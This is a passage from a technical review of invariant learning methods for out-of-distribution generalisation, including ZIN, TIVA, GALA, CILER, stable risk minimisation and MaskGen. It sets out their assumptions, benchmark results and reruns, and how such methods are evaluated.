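Under further assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to identify the stable features, and each is also necessary. One such assumption is that a spurious feature still incurs a penalty when the model combines it with other features. This assumption fails if the stable features completely determine the label, since knowing the environment then cannot reduce uncertainty any further. The proofs cover inputs whose columns are each stable or spurious, and linear mixtures of such columns. Lin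 and colleagues give no guarantee for non-linear feature extractors, which image tasks normally need.

A simulation deliberately violates each condition. Each example has two position coordinates, and the spurious relation changes along only one of them. The stable feature predicts correctly 80% of the time.

| Information used to infer environments | Condition broken | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
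|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| The coordinate that matters | None | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | Distinguishing | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input features | Preserving | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The input features and the label | Preserving | 71.1% | 58.9% |

ERM reached 56.2% on average and 16.6% in the worst case, so using the uninformative coordinate was no better than using no auxiliary information. The input features break the preserving condition because they include the spurious feature, which carries information about the label that the stable feature lacks.

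The last row shows why a method should not assign each example to a group freely. If $\rho$ can use the label, it can divide the examples by label. The penalty for every feature, stable or not, is then $H(Y \mid \Phi)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the feature is known. The full objective becomes $(1 + \lambda)\,H(Y \mid \Phi)$, which ranks features exactly as ERM does.

EIIL gives each example its own probability, which allows the same freedom. It doesn't fully revert to ERM because it uses a fixed reference model to search for the division, but it has no guarantee. In the simulation it reached 71.0% on average and 58.7% in the worst case, almost the same as ZIN with access to features and labels.

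Lin and colleagues recommend satisfying the preserving condition with variables that are neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label. The time or place of a photograph can satisfy it even if it influences which animals appear, as long as it does not help predict the label once the stable features are known. But a user who does not yet know the stable features has to judge this from prior knowledge.

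The distinguishing condition is easier to check. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, finding the range of each feature's correlations, and taking the median of these ranges. A median near zero suggests that the environments are too similar. A high median is less informative, since a spurious feature's correlation may still be the same in every environment, and the correlations that do vary may include those of stable features if the preserving condition fails.

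### What ZIN achieved

The table summarises the main results from 2022. The time-shift rows give the lowest accuracy across four test environments. The house-price row gives mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Task | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with given environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time shift, mildest setting | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Time shift, hardest setting | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
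| House prices, test error | 0.476 | 0.963 | 0.334 | 0.446 |
| CelebA smiles, worst case | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Land cover in Africa | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | – |

**Time shift.** In this simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the training period and less often in the second half. In the mildest setting, its agreement falls to 70%, and the stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. In the hardest, these figures are 90% and 80%. ZIN, which uses the time of each example, came within about a percentage point of IRM with the true environments in all six settings. EIIL did worse than ERM only in the mildest setting, where its first model gains the most from learning the stable feature.

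In the house-price experiment, the models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and predicted prices for houses built between 1950 and 2000, with prices normalised within each building year. ZIN used the building year as auxiliary information. IRM was given ten-year blocks as environments, but these are not known to be the right ones, so ZIN's advantage over IRM is unsurprising.

The CelebA task was to recognise smiles in data where most women smile and most men do not. ZIN did not receive the gender labels. With one annotated attribute as auxiliary information, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, including age, glasses and hair colour. One of the seven, "high cheekbones", is a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks, so the annotation may be an effect of the label.

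**Land cover.** The models trained on satellite data from outside Africa and classified land in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with latitude and longitude as auxiliary information, but 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover directly, which breaks the preserving condition. EIIL was only 1.3 points behind ZIN's better result, so auxiliary information gave a small advantage.

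### TIVA: searching the inputs for auxiliary information

With ZIN, the user has to choose $Z$. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method that looks for suitable variables among the inputs. It uses variables that are statistically independent of the label, which can be checked in pooled data.

The argument makes two assumptions about the causal graph. The first, *faithfulness*, is that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, not because separate effects happen to cancel. A variable that is independent of the label therefore cannot be an effect of it. The second, the *Markov property*, is that once a variable's direct causes are known, anything it does not affect provides no further information about it. The direct causes of the label are the stable features, so the chosen variables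 satisfy the preserving condition.

The first step could fail if two effects cancel out. Suppose an illness raises a patient's temperature but also leads to treatment that lowers it by the same amount on average. Temperature may then be uncorrelated with the illness even though the illness affects it.

TIVA also needs the chosen variables to reveal every spurious feature. A date column would do this in the shape-and-colour example, because the date is independent of the label while colour's agreement with the label changes over time. Without the date, only shape and colour remain, and both are related to the label, so TIVA has no variable it can use, as the impossibility theorem implies.

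The words "without domain information" in the title are somewhat misleading. Tan and colleagues included the time index as an input column in the simulation and added location to the inputs in the land-cover task. TIVA had to find the useful columns by itself, but someone had to record them first. When they replaced the time index with random noise, TIVA's worst-case accuracy in the mildest time-shift setting was 55.0%, close to ERM's 57.3%.

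For tables, TIVA trains a predictor with gates like those in heterogeneous risk minimisation and uses the columns that the predictor leaves out. This only approximates a search for independent variables, because a predictor can leave out a column that is related to the label if other columns supply the same information. For images, TIVA trains a network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict the label. A third network must be able to reconstruct the image from those features and a separate set of label-related ones.

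In the original tests, TIVA's image version reached a worst-case accuracy of 60.3% on CelebA, below ZIN's 67.3%, but TIVA did not use the annotated attributes. The version with gates reached 45.7%, slightly below ERM. TIVA had the best results on house prices, with an error of 0.305, and on land cover in Africa, with 68.3% accuracy. In the hardest time-shift setting, it reached 34.8%, compared with 7.6% for ERM and 64.7% for ZIN.

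Later reruns ranked the methods differently. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) repeated the comparisons to provide baselines for a new penalty, and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) did so again. Both papers average results over ten runs and use set-ups that differ somewhat from the originals.

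| Task and method | Original papers | 2024 rerun | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA worst case, ERM | 47.6% | 62.1% | – |
| CelebA worst case, EIIL | 50.5% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
| CelebA worst case, ZIN | 67.3% | 76.2% | 60.3% |
| CelebA worst case, TIVA | 60.3% | 61.6% | 72.8% |
| House-price error, ERM | 0.476 | 0.441 | – |
| House-price error, EIIL | 0.963 | 0.394 | 0.364 |
| House-price error, ZIN | 0.334 | 0.429 | 0.320 |
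| House-price error, TIVA | 0.305 | 0.442 | 0.387 |

EIIL beat ZIN on CelebA in one rerun and on house prices in the other. In the 2024 rerun, ZIN's advantage over ERM on house prices almost disappeared, and ZIN's error had a standard deviation of 0.199 between runs. TIVA scored 52.0% on land cover in Africa in the same rerun, well below ERM's 61.5%. ZIN's time-shift results held up much better, with 85.9% in the mildest setting and 67.5% in the hardest. The evidence for using auxiliary information is therefore strong when the data are constructed to meet its conditions, but uncertain on real data.

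### The same impossibility in graphs

In some prediction tasks, the input is a graph, such as a molecule made of atoms and bonds. The stable feature is then part of the graph, such as the group of atoms that gives a molecule its effect. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a parallel result with graphs made of two pieces. The stable piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data both pieces disagree 20% of the time, so exchanging their roles would leave that data unchanged.

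Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the task possible. *Variation sufficiency* means that each spurious piece's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments. *Variation consistency* means that the same kind of piece, stable or spurious, is the better predictor in every training environment, although learning does not require knowing which. This excludes the example above, where the spurious piece is better in one environment and worse in the other.

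They argue that variation consistency also resolves the counterexample from Lin and colleagues, but it does not. Colour is the better predictor in all four environments of that example, and the spurious feature varies in both processes, so both processes satisfy both assumptions. Their pooled data are still identical.

Their method, GALA, trains an assistant model by ERM and separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two sets. The theorem behind GALA depends on a further assumption, that this separation breaks any link between the spurious pieces in one set and those in the other, which is again an assumption about a reference model's mistakes. On the two processes with identical pooled data, the assistant would produce the same separation, and GALA would choose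 the same feature.

GALA still performed well in experiments. When the stable piece agreed with the label 70% of the time and the spurious piece 90%, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 46.2% for the best competing method. When those rates were 80% and 60%, GALA reached 84.3% and ERM 77.3%. None of the four two-piece datasets was the mirror image of another, so these experiments did not test the case covered by the impossibility result. On six drug-discovery datasets, GALA beat the best competing method by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

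*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) instead looks for stable subgraphs without inferring environments, citing work showing that nobody can recover the real environments without external information.

### A recommender with conditionally identifiable environments

In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) study recommender systems, which rank items such as restaurants for each user. A user's choices reflect both stable preferences and preferences that vary with a hidden environment, such as whether it is a working day or a weekend. Unlike IRM, their method, CILER, keeps the varying preferences because they help to rank items, but it still has to separate them from the stable ones.

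Wang and colleagues first prove that records of users' choices are not enough to separate stable preferences, $z_1$, from varying ones, $z_2$. If one model stores $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately, a second could store $z_1 + z_2$ in place of $z_1$ and subtract $z_2$ before ranking the items. The supposedly stable part of the second model would then change with the environment, but both models would predict the same choices for every user, so more data would not reveal the difference.

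CILER therefore restricts the models it considers, using observed information about each user, called context, as the auxiliary variable. The hidden environment must follow a chosen family of distributions whose parameters depend on the context. The varying preferences must follow polynomial equations whose coefficients also depend on the context. Neither restriction alone would remove all of the ambiguity.

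The guarantee is conditional on three further requirements:

- **Enough variation.** If the environment has $k$ dimensions and the chosen family has $m$ parameters for each, the context must take at least $mk + 1$ values that change the parameters in independent ways. A Gaussian family with a varying mean and variance has $m = 2$, so a three-dimensional environment needs seven such values.
- **Correct specification.** The real environment and preferences must fit the chosen family, polynomial degree and causal ordering.
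- **Recoverable scores.** Different preferences must lead to different item scores, and the users' choices must contain enough information to recover those scores.

If all three hold, the data determine the varying preferences, except for the order of their coordinates and a reversible rescaling of each one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check whether all equivalent models agree in this way, since the requirement concerns unknown distributions. To extend the guarantee to new users, they also assume that only the mix of contexts changes and that every new context falls within the range seen in training.

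They tested parts of the argument on simulated data with known hidden variables. The recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ones when the context varied enough, and 0.55 when it did not. Recovery was therefore far from complete even with enough variation.

On one synthetic and two real datasets, CILER came first on all 12 measures of ranking quality under a shift. On data from the delivery service Meituan, where the shift is between weekdays and weekends, 7.3% of users' relevant items appeared among their top 100 recommendations, compared with 5.8% for the strongest competing method and 5.5% for CILER without the polynomial restriction. On Yelp, where the shift is between regions, the relative gains were only about 3%. The real datasets do not record users' true stable preferences, so these results measure ranking quality and cannot show whether CILER separated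 the two kinds of preference correctly.

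## What can be achieved when exact invariance is out of reach?

A feature that looks stable in every training environment may still change in the next hospital or the next year. Small changes are also hard to detect in small samples. If a feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in one environment and 76% in another, 1,000 examples from each give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes about 15,000 examples from each. A statistical test can therefore reject exact invariance but never confirm it. Without environment labels, even rejection is unreliable, because processes with different stable features can produce the same pooled data.

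The search is also NP-hard, even with known environments and unlimited data. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. In their problem, the learner knows the exact covariances of all the variables in two environments and only has to decide whether some set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. The problem remains hard even when the data uniquely identify the right set. With 30 variables, an exhaustive search would have to try about a billion sets.

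Exact invariance may also not exist. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*, point out that label noise probably differs between environments, which breaks the strict condition. They also criticise methods that infer environments, including heterogeneous risk minimisation, which has the same first author, because the properties of the inferred environments are unknown and the resulting predictor therefore can't be certified as invariant. They propose measuring how much a relation varies rather than requiring it to be constant.

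### A graded measure of stability

Let $P$ be the distribution of the pooled data. A distribution $Q$ counts as a sub-population if $P$ is a mixture that contains $Q$ with a share of at least $\alpha_0$:

$$P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha) Q', \qquad \alpha_0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

$Q'$ is whatever remains, and the user chooses $\alpha_0$, which must be below one half. The *distributional stability* of the relation between features $\Phi$ and label $Y$ is

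$$\mathrm{DS}_{\alpha_0}(Y \mid \Phi; P) = \sup_{Q} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(Y \mid \Phi)\,\|\,P(Y \mid \Phi)\big),$$

where the supremum covers every sub-population of sufficient size. Despite the name, a larger value means a *less* stable relation.

Suppose every photograph in a collection has a water background and 90% show waterbirds. Someone who knows only the background would predict "waterbird" with 90% confidence. The minimum size of a sub-population determines how far its share of waterbirds can differ from 90%.

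| Minimum share | Most divergent sub-population | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Waterbirds only | 0.11 |
| 20% | Half waterbirds, half landbirds | 0.51 |
| 10% | Landbirds only | 2.30 |
| 5% | Landbirds only | 2.30 |

Lowering the minimum allows more sub-populations, so the value cannot fall. Here it stops rising at 10%, when the landbirds can form a sub-population by themselves.

Liu and colleagues show that if the supremum covers the possible environments instead of all sub-populations, a value of zero is equivalent to strict invariance. The original definition allows sub-populations selected by label, so it counts noise as instability, and only features that determine the label completely have a value of zero. If a digit's shape indicated the label and a random 10% of labels were flipped, the values in the table would be the same, because the flipped examples could form a sub-population.

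In Colored MNIST, with a minimum share of 15%, the value is 1.39 for shape and 1.90 for colour, which correctly ranks shape as more stable. But at this minimum share the value is just the logarithm of one over the feature's error rate, so the more accurate feature always looks less stable. A constant, which predicts nothing, looks more stable than either, with a value of 0.69. The measure also depends only on the pooled data, so it would still rank shape as more stable in the process where colour is the stable feature. It therefore needs the same kind of outside assumption as the other methods.

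### Worst loss and largest change

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), called group DRO when the groups are known, can use the same set of sub-populations, but it minimises the highest loss among them. Suppose a medical test is right 95% of the time for younger patients and 60% of the time for patients over 80, in every hospital. The older patients have a high loss, so DRO concentrates on them. If the model's features include each patient's age, the relation among these patients is the same as in the whole population, so their divergence is zero.

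The reverse also happens. In the first row of the table, the most divergent sub-population contains only waterbirds. A model that relies on the background does better on this sub-population than on the full collection, so DRO would ignore it.

Both ideas can be used to test a finished model. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) takes the worst-loss approach. The user specifies which variables may change their distribution, which may not, and how large a sub-population to consider. The method then finds the sub-population of that size with the highest average loss. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) covers corrupted data as well as sub-population shifts. In its comparison, adversarial training produced models that were more stable under corruptions, while a loss that emphasises high-risk examples produced models that were more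 stable under sub-population shifts. Both methods produced more stable models than ERM.

### What the error bound assumes

Small variation within the training data does not by itself limit what happens at test. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a link between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{te}}(Y \mid \Phi)\,\|\,P_{\text{tr}}(Y \mid \Phi)\big) \;\le\; s\big(\mathrm{DS}_{\alpha_0}(Y \mid \Phi; P_{\text{tr}})\big).$$

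$P_{\text{tr}}$ and $P_{\text{te}}$ are the training and test distributions. The *expansion function* $s$ is increasing, never smaller than its input, and goes to zero as its input does. If $s(x) = 2x$, for example, the relation may change at test by up to twice the largest divergence found in training. A steeper function describes a harder problem. If the relation could change without limit, no such function would exist, and Liu and colleagues call that problem unlearnable.

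Under this assumption, and if the loss never exceeds some maximum $M$, the expected loss for given features changes between training and test by an average of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-s(\mathrm{DS}_{\alpha_0})}}.$$

The proof first bounds the change in loss by $2M$ times the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It then bounds that distance using the divergence. The published version uses Pinsker's inequality, whose bound grows without limit, so its final step fails for large divergences. The result still holds because the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, also standard, gives it directly.

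Even in the most favourable case, $s(x) = x$, the bound is loose. For the three values in the bird example, the square root is 0.32, 0.63 and 0.95. With the proof's factor of two, the last two exceed 1, the most an error rate can change. The bound also limits only the *change* in loss for the same features, so a predictor that is equally bad everywhere satisfies it.

### Stable risk minimisation

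The method that follows from this theory, stable risk minimisation (SRM), minimises the training risk plus $\lambda$ times the distributional stability. It alternates between two steps.

The first step searches for the sub-population that departs most from the pooled relation. It gives example $i$ a weight $w_i$ and solves

$$\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha_0 n}.$$

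In classification, $g_i$ is the log ratio of two probabilities assigned to the correct label, the first by a model fitted to the weighted data and the second by a model fitted to all the data. In regression, $g_i$ compares the two models' squared errors, each divided by its noise variance. The method alternates between updating the weights and updating the weighted model. The upper limit on $w_i$ enforces the minimum size. With 2,000 examples and $\alpha_0 = 0.1$, no weight can exceed 1/200, so for fixed models the best choice is to spread the weight evenly over the 200 examples with the largest $g_i$.

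The second step trains the representation and predictor to reduce the divergence for that sub-population, $Q^*$. Liu and colleagues approximate the divergence with gradients, which gives the objective

$$R_{\text{tr}} + \lambda\, \big(\nabla R_{\text{tr}} - \nabla R_{Q^*}\big)^{\top} \nabla R_{Q^*}.$$

The penalty is zero when the risk has the same gradient on both sets of data. As printed, though, it is negative when the training gradient is zero and the other gradient is not, so minimising it would increase the mismatch. A divergence cannot be negative, so the sign is probably a misprint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for the approximate algorithm.

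They tested SRM on two simulations. The first is a regression task similar to the earlier selection experiment. A spurious variable is positively correlated with the label in 2,000 training examples and weakly negatively correlated with it in another 200. The negative correlation is stronger in all the test environments. The second is a classification task with equal numbers of stable and spurious dimensions. The spurious dimensions indicate the correct label for 90% of the examples in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and none in the test data.

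| Method | Regression, mean test error | Classification, 5 stable dimensions | Classification, 10 stable dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.16 | 36.4% | 52.6% |
| DRO | 1.97 | 42.7% | 61.6% |
| EIIL | 2.04 | 57.1% | 40.6% |
| KerHRM | 1.66 | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 1.78 | 38.6% | 44.8% |
| SRM | 1.32 | 70.3% | 69.7% |

SRM has the best average in every column. Its lead over KerHRM is uncertain, because KerHRM's standard deviation is 0.47 in the regression and at least 14 points in the classification. SRM's results vary less, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 6 to 7 points. But its classification scores could be much higher. At the noise levels given for that task, a classifier that used only the stable dimensions could reach about 90% accuracy with five of them and 97% with ten.

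The regression test also favours methods that emphasise the minority, since every test environment has a stronger form of the minority's kind of relation. SRM received a minimum share close to the true one (0.10 where the minority made up 0.09, and 0.15 where the paper gives 0.17). The exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in the classification task stayed high for any minimum share between 0.05 and 0.17. Accuracy dropped at smaller values, where the worst sub-population contained too few examples.

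Liu and colleagues used census records to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They trained on 2,000 people from Massachusetts and tested on the other 49 US states. SRM had the highest average accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), and its accuracy varied least between states. The paper shows these results only in charts, without numbers for the size of the gain.

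### Creating environments by transforming the data

SRM looks for variation already in the data, whereas universal adaptive environment discovery, the 2025 method of Matymov and colleagues described earlier, creates it by transforming the examples. A number $\gamma$ controls each transformation. In Colored MNIST, $\gamma$ is the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label, and in Rotated MNIST it selects one of five angles. For a continuous $\gamma$, a small network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. For a discrete $\gamma$, the method learns a probability for each option. Each batch uses five values drawn from the learned distribution for the digit datasets and three for Waterbirds.

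The backend can be IRM, risk extrapolation, CORAL or Group DRO. For Group DRO, Matymov and colleagues replace the maximum over environments with a smooth version:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[e^{\lambda R^{\gamma}}\big],$$

where $R^{\gamma}$ is the risk after transformation $\gamma$. If two equally likely environments have risks of 0.1 and 0.4, this gives 0.26 for $\lambda = 1$, close to the average, and 0.37 for $\lambda = 20$, closer to the worst.

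| Task | Backend with fixed environments | Backend with learned environments |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| Rotated MNIST, IRM | 65.8% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO, ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO, ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Waterbirds, risk extrapolation, ResNet-18 | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, CORAL, ResNet-18 | 73.0% | 75.0% |

All the figures are worst-case accuracies. What the method learned explains the two largest gains. On Rotated MNIST, it learned a nearly uniform distribution over all five angles. Ordinary IRM was trained on only two of the angles, and the other three appeared only at test time. Much of the 28-point difference therefore comes from the method's training on the test angles.

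On Colored MNIST, the learned distribution over the probability that colour disagrees with the label had a mean of about 0.35, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 in the standard environments. At 0.35, colour agrees with the label 65% of the time and shape 75%, so shape becomes the better predictor and even ERM would mostly follow it. IRM with two well-chosen fixed environments (0.2 and 0.8) reached 72.2% accuracy, practically the same as with the learned distribution.

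When Matymov and colleagues removed the term that keeps the distribution near its starting point, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 67.5% and the mean fell to 0.198. Colour then agreed with the label about 80% of the time, so the method had moved back towards environments where the shortcut works.

They also prove a guarantee for new mixtures of the transformations. If the test mixture has a divergence of at most $\rho$ from the learned one, the expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, apart from sampling error. This bound is 0.1 for $\rho = 0.02$ and 0.5 for $\rho = 0.5$. The guarantee does not cover a test mixture that includes a transformation with zero probability under the learned distribution, because the divergence is then infinite.

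By choosing the transformations, the user supplies outside knowledge that pooled data lack. For example, someone who writes a transformation that recolours digits already suspects that colour is a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the method also needed group labels, because it used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

### When unstable features are worth keeping

Even a perfectly invariant predictor can discard useful information. Gu and colleagues describe a classifier for cows and camels, trained on data in which the background matches the animal 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Ignoring the background is the safest choice if a future environment reverses the relation, but the background remains informative wherever it still matches the animal more than half the time.

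Their remedy for linear models with known environments is a penalty that can be turned up gradually:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^{\top}X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j} w_j |\beta_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes variable $j$. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary pooled regression. As $\gamma$ grows, the method penalises less stable variables more heavily, and under additional conditions the solution eventually becomes the invariant one. The user can choose any value of $\gamma$ in between.

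Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for medical images in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*. Their method, MaskGen, trains without environment labels and is used for segmentation, which means marking the organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan. They call the image intensities *unstable* because they change with the scanner and type of scan. They take *stable* features from anatomix, a network trained on synthetic scans to be insensitive to such changes.

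They prove that if the unstable input $X_u$ adds any information about the label to the stable input $X_s$, then in every environment $e$

$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H(Y \mid X_s).$$

The best predictor for a given environment uses both the stable and the unstable input. In Colored MNIST, shape alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled training data, while shape and colour together leave 0.51 bits. At test, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, they leave 0.40 bits, but the best rule there treats colour as evidence for the opposite label from the one it indicates in training. Diaz and colleagues infer that adding the unstable input improves performance in any environment. This does not follow, because the reduction in uncertainty assumes a predictor fitted separately to each environment, and a single trained model may still do worse with the extra input.

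A network given both the image and the stable features tends to rely on the image. MaskGen therefore hides each input channel at random during training, often at a rate of 50% or 75%. In a simplified version that hides either the whole image or all the stable features, the training loss is a weighted average of three risks, one for each combination of visible inputs. When the image is hidden, a model that ignores the stable features can only guess, so training pushes it to use them. Diaz and colleagues prove that training cannot settle on a model that ignores the stable features, provided that learning from them alone does not conflict with learning from both inputs. Gradients measured during training mostly met this condition. However, the theorem guarantees only that the model uses the stable features when the image is hidden, whereas at test time the model sees both inputs.

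The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. GIN+IPA, which distorts training images with random filters, was the best competing method on average.

| Images and what changes at test | ERM | GIN+IPA | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
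| Brain blood vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Heart, mild or moderate to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Abdominal MRI, different imaging phase | 25.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, different site | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

MaskGen's average rank among ten methods was 1.5. Its gains were larger with only five training subjects. In that setting, it scored 53.4 on the abdominal organs, compared with 5.4 for ERM and 37.8 for the best competitor. On the prostate, it scored 64.2, compared with 27.8 for ERM and 53.2 for the best competitor.

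The most direct evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes from a comparison with training on the stable features alone. On validation data, the best masked combination outperformed this baseline on all six datasets, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Without masking, the combination did so on only three. So the image contains useful information that the stable features lack, and masking helps the network use it. However, the features are only approximately stable, so this is not a pure test of invariance.

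Some of MaskGen's advantage over other methods comes from the pretrained model anatomix, which most of them did not use. However, fine-tuning anatomix directly scored only 17.3 on the brain blood vessels, so pretraining does not explain all of the advantage. MaskGen also had a better average rank than four methods that adapt to unlabelled test images. It increased training time per step by 26% on the brain tumour data, compared with 450% for GIN+IPA.

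## How are these methods tested, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A model that relies on a spurious feature can have high average accuracy, so researchers test these methods on data where the spurious relation has changed. The score depends on the measure, the test data and how the researchers chose the model's settings.

### Measures of prediction

With several test environments, the usual summary is the mean error, the standard deviation of the error across environments, and the largest error. Consider two models with these errors in three environments:

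| Model | Errors | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model B is perfectly stable, but a model that gives the same answer for every example can be too. Model A has the lower mean and the higher maximum. Without the third environment, A would also have the lower maximum, so the ranking depends on which environments the tester includes.

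Another common measure is accuracy when a correlation reverses. On the Colored MNIST test set, a classifier that follows shape scores 75%, but one that predicts the opposite of the label each colour indicated in training would score 90%. Training data alone would not produce such a classifier, but a researcher who tunes a model on data resembling the test set could make it rely more on this reversed rule. Testing at several strengths of the correlation would reveal that reliance.

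Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$\min_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group $g$, and $\hat y_i$ and $y_i$ are the predicted and true labels. Its precision depends on the size of that group. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 85% on them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Many published differences between methods are no larger than this.

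Average accuracy can also be calculated in different ways. Misclassifying 40% of waterbirds on land barely changes the weighted average used in the original Waterbirds paper, but it lowers a plain average over the test images by 4.4 points, because 11% of those images show waterbirds on land.

Some studies instead report average group accuracy, which counts every group equally. This average can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data, was tested on recognising blond hair. It raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

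### Measures of the inferred environments

If the true groups are known, researchers can count how many examples the frontend puts in the right one. They can also measure what share of a minority group the frontend captures, and what share of the resulting group belongs to that minority. Even without the true groups, they can measure how much the relation between features and label differs between the inferred environments.

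A division can match the true groups poorly and still be just what the backend needs. Take 1,000 Colored MNIST images, half from each original training environment:

| Division | Images in the right original environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original environments | 100% | 80% and 90% | 75% in both |
| The originals, with 10% of images misplaced at random | 90% | 81% and 89% | 75% in both |
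| By whether colour agrees with the label | 55% | 0% and 100% | 75% in both |
| Random halves | 50% | 85% in both | 75% in both |

How well a split matches the original environments can be a misleading measure of how useful it is to the backend. Splitting the images by whether colour agrees with the label recovers the original environments hardly better than chance. But colour's reliability then differs by 100 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 10 between the original environments, while shape is equally reliable in both groups. On Waterbirds, a frontend that marks every training image as "bird and background match" is right 95% of the time, but it puts all the images in one group.

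A large difference between environments does not show that the division is good, since dividing the data by label also produces one. The tester also has to check that the stable feature's relation to the label is the same in every environment, which requires knowing which feature is stable. That is usually possible only with constructed data.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four datasets, using methods that need group labels. Each dataset has a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute. In the chest X-ray dataset, these are fluid around the lungs, the presence of a pacemaker and the patient's sex. The presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relies on pacemakers is therefore more accurate for one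 sex, so grouping patients by sex seems the natural remedy.

The test data contain all eight combinations of the three variables in equal numbers. For each way of grouping the training data, Alloula and colleagues calculated how closely reweighting the groups could match this balance. The table gives the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence of the balanced data from the reweighted data. (The paper's formula reverses the two distributions, but its numbers match this direction.) The last column gives the lower of the accuracies for the second attribute's two groups, such as the two sexes. Each figure is an average over the four datasets and, except for ERM, over two methods, Group DRO and resampling the groups to equal size.

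| Groups used in training | Remaining divergence | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% |
| Random groups | 0.527 | 69.3% |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4% |
| Spurious attribute and label (four groups) | 0.113 | 77.9% |
| Whether the spurious attribute agrees with the label (two groups) | 0.113 | 77.2% |
| All three variables (eight groups) | 0 | 79.2% |

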